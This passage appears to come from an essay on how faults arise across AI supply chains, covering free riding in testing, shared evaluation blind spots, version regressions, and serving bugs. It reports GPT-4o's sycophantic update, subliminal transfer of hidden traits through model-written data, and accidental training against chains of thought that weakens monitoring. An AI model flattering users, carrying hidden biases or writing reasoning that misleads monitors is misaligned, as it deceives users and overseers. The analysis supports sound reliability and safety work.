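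The researchers looked for data cascades, their term for data problems that compound and cause harm downstream. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The effects were delayed and hard to see, and included costly rework, abandoned projects and harm to communities. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

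A data cascade isn't necessarily a coordination failure. The dust example would be one if clinic staff knew about the dust and nobody asked them. The 92% is a share of people, not projects, and the researchers recruited their sample partly through personal contacts. It shows that people in the field were familiar with such problems, but not how often projects had them.

The study explains data cascades partly by incentives, since the practitioners' field rewarded work on models and gave little credit for work on data. The researchers thought that more deliberate practices could have avoided most cascades. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, adds that data work can involve collectors, annotators and developers as well as database, legal and licensing teams. With so many participants and so little credit, each might reasonably leave the work to another.

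*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organizations. Software engineers and data scientists, who may well share an employer, had trouble agreeing on what the system should do, exchanging data, and fitting the model into the rest of the software. Most of the difficulties concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process.

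Both studies are dated in one respect, because few of these teams would have built on a general model from another company. A newer interview study, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), also covers synthetic data, model-generated labels and judgments, and the information agents work from. These add sources of error that the earlier teams rarely faced.

### Who gains from checking

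A party that could find a fault may still prefer to let someone else look for it. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses this problem for programmers and system administrators whose separate efforts determine whether a shared system works. Reliability is then a public good, because everyone benefits from it regardless of who did the work, and each party is tempted to contribute too little.

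How serious this is depends on how the efforts combine. Varian distinguishes three cases, using a city's defences as an example. The city's safety depends on the builders' total effort if they all contribute to the strength of one wall, on the weakest effort if attackers come in at the wall's lowest point, and on the strongest effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Suppose the medical app's developer buys transcription from a speech-to-text supplier. A working product is worth 10 to the developer and 4 to the supplier, which has many other customers. Effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and total effort $x$ gives reliability $1 - e^{-x}$. Additional effort raises reliability at a rate equal to the current chance of failure, so the first units help most.

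In the first case, efforts add up, as when both companies test finished summaries and look for different faults. The developer keeps working until another unit of effort would bring in no more than it costs, which happens when 10 times the chance of failure equals 1, at a reliability of 0.90. Another unit is then worth only 0.4 to the supplier, less than its cost of 1, so the supplier does nothing. For the two companies together, more effort is worth its cost until 14 times the chance of failure equals 1, at a reliability of 0.93.

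Now suppose each company has to keep drug names intact in its own part of the process, and the product is only as reliable as the more careless company's part. The supplier stops adding effort when 4 times the chance of failure equals 1, at a reliability of 0.75, and the developer gains nothing by going further alone. To raise reliability, both have to work harder, at a joint cost of 2 per unit, so the best level for the two together is 0.86, where 14 times the chance of failure equals 2.

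| How efforts combine | Reliability the parties choose | Best for both together | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| The weaker effort decides | At most 0.75 | 0.86 | At least 0.38 |
| The stronger effort decides | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The last column shows the two companies' combined loss from not choosing the best level of effort, in the same units as their benefits. When efforts add up, the supplier's free riding looks unfair but causes only a small loss in this example. When the weaker effort determines the result, the loss is about six times as large, even at the best outcome the companies would choose on their own. The loss can be larger still, because any lower level of equal effort is also stable. For example, if the supplier expects the developer to do nothing, it has no reason to do anything itself.

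The developer could pay the supplier to do more work. Moving from 0.75 to 0.86 would cost the supplier about 0.13 and benefit the developer by about 0.51, so a payment between these amounts would leave both better off. But the developer would have to verify that the supplier had done the extra work, and the accountability horizon makes that difficult.

The order in which parties act also matters. Suppose their efforts add up and the second party can see what the first has done. If the supplier goes first, it does nothing, and the developer does enough to keep reliability at 0.90. If the developer goes first, it can do nothing and leave the work to the supplier, which raises reliability only to 0.75. The developer prefers this because its net gain is 7.5 instead of about 6.7. Varian concludes that the party with less to gain relative to its costs should move first. In AI supply chains, the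 upstream company usually acts first. That is harmless if it has little at stake, but a base-model developer with a lot at stake could release a model with little testing because it expects its customers to do the rest.

Adding parties can raise or lower reliability. If their efforts add up, reliability depends on the party with the most to gain relative to its costs, and a larger group is more likely to include one with a lot to gain. If the weakest effort decides, reliability depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its costs, so each added party could lower it. In the example, a third company that gains only 2 from the product would lower the best stable outcome from 0.75 to 0.50. This happens because the parties differ. If all have the same benefits and costs, Varian finds that the number of parties makes no difference in the weakest-effort case, and that the level of effort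 they would choose is also the best one for the group.

Varian's basic model is theoretical, and the numbers in the example are invented. The model assumes that each party knows how its effort affects reliability, and it leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which give suppliers a reason to do more. It also counts only the parties' own benefits. If a reliable summary is worth another 20 to patients, the best level rises to 0.97 where efforts add up and 0.94 where the weaker effort determines reliability. Neither company has a reason to aim that high unless something, such as liability, makes it bear the patients' losses.

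### Checks that share a blind spot

Efforts add up when the parties' checks are independent, meaning that a fault that escapes one check is no more likely than any other fault to escape the second. If one party misses a share $e^{-x_1}$ of faults and the other misses $e^{-x_2}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their efforts, then together they miss $e^{-(x_1+x_2)}$, which depends only on their total effort. If both run the same tests, the second run finds nothing new, and only the more thorough check counts.

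Suppose the app developer, the evaluation contractor and a hospital each miss 10% of the app's faults. If their checks are independent, all three miss only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of the faults. Now suppose they all use the same public collection of recorded visits, which includes no interpreters or noisy wards, and 8% of the faults show up only in visits like those. All three miss that 8%. Each also misses another 2% of the faults, but if those misses are independent, all three miss almost none of the same ones. In total, all three miss about 8% of the faults, 80 times as many as with independent checks.

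Adding more checkers that use the same collection of recordings would change almost nothing. A fourth checker with different recordings could be much less careful and still help a great deal. If it missed 40% of faults, including 40% of those outside the shared collection, the share of faults that every checker misses would fall from about 8% to 3.2%.

Shared documentation, like shared tests, can give different parties the same blind spots. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) concerns a long-standing documentation error in the public UCI heart disease dataset. Researchers who rely on the same wrong description can check one another's calculations and still agree on a wrong answer. Similarly, the eye-disease models that Sambasivan and colleagues describe could have passed any number of tests on clean images. AI evaluators can cause the same problem. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*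 cites research showing that language models have their own biases when they judge other models' outputs. If the contractor and the hospital use the same model to grade summaries, they may well overlook the same omissions.

Each checker misses 10% of faults whether or not they share the collection, so the problem shows up in the overlap between their misses, not in their separate records. Two independent checkers would both miss 1% of faults, while two who share the collection would both miss about 8%. Somebody could measure the overlap by planting known faults and comparing which ones each checker finds. The planted faults would have to come from outside the shared collection, for example from doctors' complaints, or the test would have the same blind spot.

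Making a new collection of recordings takes money, patients' consent and clinicians' time, while the public one is free to use. If the hospital, the developer or the contractor made a new one and shared it, the other two would benefit without paying, so each has some reason to wait for another to act.

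## Faults that enter through repeated training and new versions

Developers retrain models often, and each round can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. So the medical app's developer, the evaluation contractor and a hospital could test the summaries with three different collections of recordings and still learn nothing about next month's model.

### Why a change in one place shows up in another

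In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summed up their experience at Google in the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In ordinary software, an engineer can often rewrite one part, confirm that it still returns the same results, and leave the rest alone. But the parts of a trained model adjust to one another during training, so changing one can affect the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement. The rule applies to the input data, the choice of training examples, the learning settings and the threshold for stopping training.

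A model with only two inputs is enough to show the effect. Suppose it estimates a patient's weight from two scales whose random errors are independent, average zero, and have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The most precise weighted average gives the first scale a share of

$$w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

When the two scales have equal variances, each reading counts for half of the model's estimate. If the manufacturer improves the first scale so that its variance falls to a quarter, retraining raises its share to 0.8 and cuts the other's to 0.2, even though nobody changed the second scale. If the first scale later develops a fault and reads 10 kilograms too high, the estimate will be off by 8 kilograms instead of 5. A language model has billions of weights that shift together in this way, and no formula predicts which behaviours will change.

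Sculley and colleagues describe how a model can learn to work with an input whose values are systematically wrong, then perform worse when someone corrects those values without notice. In the medical app, for example, the speech-to-text supplier might give each drug name a confidence score that is ten points too high. The app's developer finds by trial and error that names scoring under 90 need a doctor's review. When the supplier corrects the scores, a name that used to get 95 gets 85, and the app sends almost every drug name to the doctor.

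They also warn that improving one model can make a combination of models less accurate. Suppose the app compares transcripts from two speech-to-text models and asks the doctor about any word on which they differ. Each model gets 10 words in 100 wrong, but never the same ones, so the doctor sees every error. A new version of the first model gets only 5 wrong. But if the second model also makes those 5 mistakes, the transcripts agree on them, and the wrong words go into the record without the app asking the doctor about them.

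Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a system that reads a model's output without the model's team knowing. They say engineers under deadline pressure will naturally use whatever signal is most convenient. They drew on experience inside one company and didn't measure how often any of this happened. But that company had enough of these problems to write a paper about them even though it could access all of its own code, and separate companies can see much less of one another's systems.

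### Parts that fit only one version

Entanglement also ties the pieces that a downstream company builds to the model version it built them for. Many companies fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the base model's own weights alone. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for the weights in use:

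$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W_0$ is a block of the base model's weights, $B$ and $A$ are two thin blocks that training fills in, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is the width of the thin blocks and limits how many independent directions the correction can have. A $W_0$ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 64,000.

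Training chooses $BA$ to make up the difference between $W_0$ and what the task needs. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the old base model and the task needs 2.6, so the adapter adds 0.6. If that weight is 2.5 in a new base model, the old adapter raises it to 3.1, which is further from 2.6 than it was without the adapter. Real weights don't line up this neatly, because a newly trained base model may do the same work with quite different weights. If the blocks in the two models have different sizes, the adapter will at least fail to load, but if the sizes match, it may load and give bad answers.

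Sculley and colleagues noticed a similar problem with models that learn to correct another model's output. Once several corrections depend on one model, improving it can make the whole system worse, which leaves the engineers stuck with the old version.

Search indexes have the same weakness. Suppose the medical app looks up hospital guidelines by meaning. An embedding model turns each guideline into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the index stores. When a doctor asks a question, the same model turns it into an embedding too, and the app retrieves the guidelines with the closest embeddings. A new version of the model may produce very different embeddings for the same texts. If the developer uses it for the questions but keeps the old index, the search will still return guidelines, but they will be the wrong ones. The developer has to embed every guideline again with the new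 version before switching.

A prompt is easier to carry over, because any model can read it. But developers usually arrive at the wording by testing it on one version, and some lines exist only to suppress that version's recurring faults. A prompt can also be the only place where a repair exists. In its 2026 report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It dealt with this largely by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and said it was working on the problem in training for future releases. This was a sensible way to protect claude.ai's users quickly, but an outside company building on the same model wouldn't get the repair unless it copied the wording or found the problem itself.

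*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42.8% of models rely on other models. The researchers started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and software. Only 2,008 of the applications listed the models they used, 2,975 in all. The researchers then followed the links between fine-tuned models and their predecessors in both directions and reached 109,211 models. The links come largely from what uploaders chose to write about their own models, so the dataset probably misses some dependencies.

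### When a better version breaks what worked

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the medical app's developer tests two versions on the same 1,000 visits, and correct summaries rise from 900 to 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
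| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 70 summaries that the old version got wrong and breaks 50 that it got right, for a net gain of 20. Users relied on the 900 that the old version got right, and 5.6% of those now fail. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a hospital that depends on 20 kinds of visit, all of which the old version handled correctly, would have about a 68% chance of seeing at least one fail.

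The two totals don't show the number of negative flips. The new version's 80 errors might all be visits that the old version also got wrong, which would mean no negative flips, or they might all be among the 900 that the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the developer should expect about 72 flips. So when a supplier reports only an improvement from 90% to 92%, its customers can't know how many flips there are without a case-by-case comparison.

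Language models make versions harder to compare because they can answer the same request differently each time. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every visit, two runs of the same version over 1,000 visits will show about 90 apparent negative flips, where the first run succeeds and the second fails. A developer therefore needs several runs of each version, or it will mistake ordinary inconsistency for a regression.

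Backward-compatible updating tries to reduce negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019 to penalize a new model more heavily for errors on cases that its predecessor got right, since people who work with a model learn when to trust it. Yan and colleagues took up negative flips in image classifiers in 2021. In a simple form of the method, the developer minimizes

$$\text{errors} + \lambda \times \text{negative flips},$$

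where $\lambda$ sets how much a flip counts beyond an ordinary error. Suppose one candidate makes 80 errors, including 50 flips, and another makes 90 errors, including 10 flips. The second scores better as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. Someone has to decide whether 10 extra errors are a fair price for 40 fewer surprises, and the answer may differ between a hospital that has used the app for years and one that starts tomorrow.

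The method also needs a list of cases to protect. The base model's developer can apply the penalty but doesn't have the hospitals' recordings. The app's developer has recordings but can't retrain the base model because it has only network access to it.

People can also disagree about whether a new version has become worse at a task. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that the later one was much worse at recognizing prime numbers and at writing code that ran without editing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version tended to call any number prime and the June version tended to call any number composite, so the score fell because the model's usual answer had changed, though neither version could tell primes from composites. Some of the code had failed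 only because the June version put formatting marks around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this was poor evidence of lost ability. But if a company's software automatically ran code written by GPT-4, the formatting marks would still have broken its product, so for that company they were a negative flip.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also break its own product by combining changes that each looked harmless. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

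OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May and which reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

According to the second account, OpenAI often tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. This time the changes included ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence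 of a broad effect.

Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 1.5 points. The frank answer still leads by 2.5 points after any one change and by 1 point after any two. With all three, it trails by half a point, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the changes singly or in pairs would not have revealed the problem.

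OpenAI did test the combined model, and its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in these tests too, so the A/B test probably had much the same blind spot as the new reward. If people rate flattery highly, it will look like an improvement both in training and in the test.

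Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good numbers and chose to launch. Its account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person or team that decided.

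This was partly a coordination failure. The company had researchers working on closely related problems, but its launch process didn't use their work. Someone who knew the research and was involved in the launch could probably have caught the fault. Overruling the testers was a different kind of failure, because whoever made that decision apparently knew about the testers' doubts and misjudged them.

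OpenAI monitored the new version for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes.

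OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates first with volunteers, and to announce even subtle ones. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, on qualitative evidence if necessary. This last promise matters most, if OpenAI keeps it, because the testers in April had some sense of the danger but no power to stop the launch.

### A habit that outlived its cause

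OpenAI could undo the April update because it still had the previous version and people noticed the fault within days. A fault that appears more slowly can get into the next model's training material before anyone traces it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed at the time. When GPT-5.4 produced even more, an investigation found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality setting. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

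The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the words became more common with that prompt during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

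The habit could then spread to later models, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it had never offered the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress them.

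The main evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is that the two rates rose together, which OpenAI says only "suggests" transfer. Finding the words in the fine-tuning data makes the route to GPT-5.5 more believable. This fault was easy to see because the word "goblins" stands out. A model that had learned to leave out allergies could pass on that habit in the same way, but it would be harder to detect because there would be no odd word to search for.

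### What a later developer can't fully undo

Faults of this kind spread beyond one company when the model does. A company that fine-tunes another company's model inherits earlier choices whose effects may be hard to recognize. In the bird experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, stronger fairness penalties upstream left downstream developers with a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The experiment also shows how much results can depend on a definition.

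The researchers used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity means that the model labels the same share of pictures "water bird" on land and water backgrounds. Equalized false positive rates mean that it mislabels the same share of land birds as water birds on each background. Equalized odds also require it to correctly label the same share of water birds on each. In the data, 40% of the pictures showed water birds on water, and each of the other three combinations made up 20%. So two thirds of the birds on water were water birds, compared with half of those on land. A perfectly accurate model would therefore break demographic parity by about 17 percentage points but satisfy the other two definitions exactly. This fits the experiment's result that accuracy conflicted more with demographic parity than with equal false positive rates.

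A base model's documentation might say only that its developer trained it to be fair, but the downstream company would need to know which definition of fairness the developer used. Using the same definition wouldn't necessarily help, because the researchers saw no consistent difference between matching and mismatched definitions.

They also give a theoretical reason why a constraint can persist after fine-tuning seems to have removed it. Let $\varepsilon_p$ measure how much the base model's output can still vary with one attribute, such as the background, and let $\varepsilon_v$ measure the same for the fine-tuned model. Let $\eta_v$ measure how much the fine-tuned model's output varies with a second attribute that the downstream developer cares about. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of weights that fine-tuning learns, then

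$$\frac{\varepsilon_v}{\varepsilon_p}\,C_5 \;\le\; \|\mathbf{r}\| \;\le\; \eta_v\,C_6.$$

Undoing the upstream constraint means letting $\varepsilon_v$ grow, which requires larger weights, but the developer also has to keep $\eta_v$ small to meet its own constraint, and that requires smaller weights. With $C_5 = 1$, $C_6 = 10$, $\varepsilon_p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_v = 0.3$, the size of $\mathbf{r}$ must be at least 3, so $\eta_v$ can't go below 0.3. If the base model's developer had been twice as strict, with $\varepsilon_p = 0.05$, and the constants had stayed the same, the limit would be 0.6. The constants actually depend on the weights of the two models, so the limit wouldn't simply double.

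A company that checks only whether its model still satisfies the upstream definition may therefore conclude that the constraint is gone, when it is still harming the model in other ways. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning changes only the final layer, as it did in the experiment. The researchers also drew the data for both stages from the same collection, to isolate the effect of the base model. A hospital's recordings would differ from the base model's training data, so it would be harder to tell whether the base model or the difference in data had caused a poor result.

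### Traits that pass through model-written data

The goblins were visible in the text that OpenAI reused, but some traits can pass to another model through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on what remains, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

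The result depends heavily on how the student model is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a rank-1 adapter, the most restricted kind.

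Nief and colleagues had concluded from earlier experiments that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, strongest at middle ranks and absent when all the weights could change. Feng and colleagues dispute this, saying that the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They also strengthened transfer in high-rank adapters by penalizing large changes to the weights or by supplying more distinct examples, but not by repeating a small set of examples.

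These findings point to restraint in general, called regularization, rather than to adapters in particular. That is awkward because developers use regularization partly to prevent unwanted changes to a model during fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that restrained training favours simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be simpler for the student to learn than the numbers' pattern directly.

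The effect also depends on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training. They trained it with a rank-8 adapter on data from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt, and 0.9% under a prompt that correctly identified it as Qwen. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. This may not reassure an application operator much, since it would normally fine-tune with the same system prompt it uses in the product.

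Results differ between models too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer of a cat preference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and rules out the fine-tuning procedure as the source, but Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the method worked to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans". Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, although Cloud and colleagues believed that teacher and student had to share one.

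A company can also pass on a preference without generating any text. In a method called logit-linear selection, it starts with an existing collection in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. It keeps the pairs for which a biased system prompt $s$ most increases a model's lean towards the preferred answer. The score for a pair is

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)},$$

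where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $p$ is the question, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is 3 times as likely as the rejected one with the system prompt and 1.5 times as likely without it, $w$ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give the student the bias, even though the company only chose among answers that already existed. Here too, low-rank adapters picked up the bias more strongly than training of all the weights.

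Suppose a data supplier uses a model to write practice transcripts for the medical app, and the app's developer trains a small adapter on them. If the supplier's model descends from the same base model as the app's, it might pass on a habit that no reader of the transcripts would find. The experiments deal mostly with simple preferences, so it's unclear whether a habit such as leaving out allergies would pass on this way. An attacker might try to exploit the effect, but a supplier could also cause it by accident. It would help the app's developer if the supplier included a couple of lines saying which model wrote or selected the data and what system prompt it used.

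### Training errors found late

Sometimes the fault is in the training code. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but is a poor guide to what it will do. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the programs that score a model's work during reinforcement learning.

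Both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that they failed to keep chains of thought hidden from the code that scores models during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's cases. Anthropic reported that a technical error let the scoring code see about 8% of the chains of thought during the training of its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed a much smaller number near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A miscommunication caused the exposure in Opus 4's training.

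Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. That seems fair, since finding one error is a good reason to look for others. Successive models often share training code, so a mistake in it can recur in each model until somebody finds it. The people who monitor the models' reasoning may not work on that code, and could keep trusting the chain of thought without knowing that training had rewarded it.

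Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the scoring models in some of the training for recent OpenAI models were mistakenly able to read the chains of thought. OpenAI found these errors by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it over past training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. To be more certain, a developer would need to train the same model again without the error and compare the two, which would be very expensive for a large model. Scanning old training runs is much cheaper, and it can find a mistake shared by several models before the developer repeats it in the next one.

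## Faults between the model and its users: chips, hosts and applications

A product can get worse even when its model's weights stay the same, because a lot of software runs between the weights and the user. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which one set of weights scored 0.08% on a maths benchmark when the software cut answers off after eight tokens (fragments of text), and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024. Some companies set less extreme limits that are still too low for hard questions, and many other settings can be wrong too. Besides the host's machines and the harness, each answer depends on a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for particular chips, and on the code that picks each word. Different teams or companies usually look after these parts.

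### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults, none of them in the models' weights.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for inputs of up to a million tokens, and some ordinary requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

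The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on 25 August to its servers with Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third fault, in the compiler for the same chips, sometimes removed the most likely token from the choices.

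The first fault affected a much larger share of users than 0.8%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of getting a bad answer, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one. But the chances weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted.

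Anthropic had an unusually complete view of the system for a company in its position, but the knowledge was still divided. Users saw the bad answers. The engineers could change the servers, but privacy rules limited when they could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance. The misrouting was at least partly a coordination failure, because someone who had the complaints, the conversations and the list of recent changes together could probably have found it much sooner.

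### The word that went missing

The compiler fault involved how Claude's next token is chosen. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then keeps the most likely ones, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose the medical app is summarizing a visit in which the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, and the model is about to write the drug's name. These probabilities are invented, and the shortlist covers at least 99% of the total probability.

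| Next word | Model's probability | Chance with a correct shortlist | Chance if the top word is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 95% | 95.5% | 0% |
| amoxicillin | 3% | 3.0% | 66.7% |
| aspirin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| all others | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The model worked correctly and assigned nearly all the probability to "penicillin", the right answer. But with that word missing, the software has to choose between two wrong drugs, and the summary still reads fluently. At a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely word available, it would write "amoxicillin" every time.

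Anthropic first saw the top word disappear in December 2024, at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround. It later found a cause in how the chips handled numbers. Its models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor works in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same word as most likely sometimes didn't. For example, the 16-bit format rounds 0.95 to about 0.9492. If one step calculates the highest probability as 0.95 and another searches the rounded probabilities for a word that reaches 0.95, it finds none.

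On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that dealt with this mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a shortcut that the software used to find the most likely words without sorting them all. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely words, but it returned completely wrong results for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). An answer about a patient's allergy, for example, could therefore be right or wrong depending on how many other people were using the service.

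The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which calculations ran just before it and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which turned out to have a much smaller speed penalty than it once had.

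The compiler's engineers had developed the shortcut and Anthropic had written the workaround, but apparently neither side knew about the deeper fault while the workaround was hiding it. The fault's first appearance therefore probably wasn't a coordination failure as defined here. Engineers often remove a workaround once they have fixed the problem it was for, and nothing indicated that this one was also hiding another fault.

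### One model on three services

Customers can get Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, as Anthropic had promised in its documentation, but the services built on them differed in quality that month.

| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
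| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August to 2 September | None | None |
| Missing top word | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, possible in two other models | None | None |
| Routing fix complete | 16 September | 18 September | 16 September |

The first row gives peak rates for Anthropic's own service and Bedrock but an overall rate for Vertex AI, because Anthropic gives only that figure. The peak rate on Anthropic's own service was almost 90 times the peak on Bedrock, and on Vertex AI at most one request in 250,000 was misrouted. If the medical app's developer had used Bedrock while its evaluation contractor tested the same snapshot directly with Anthropic, the contractor could have reported faults that the doctors rarely saw. If the developer had used Anthropic's service and the contractor had tested on Bedrock, the contractor would have approved a product that was failing in use.

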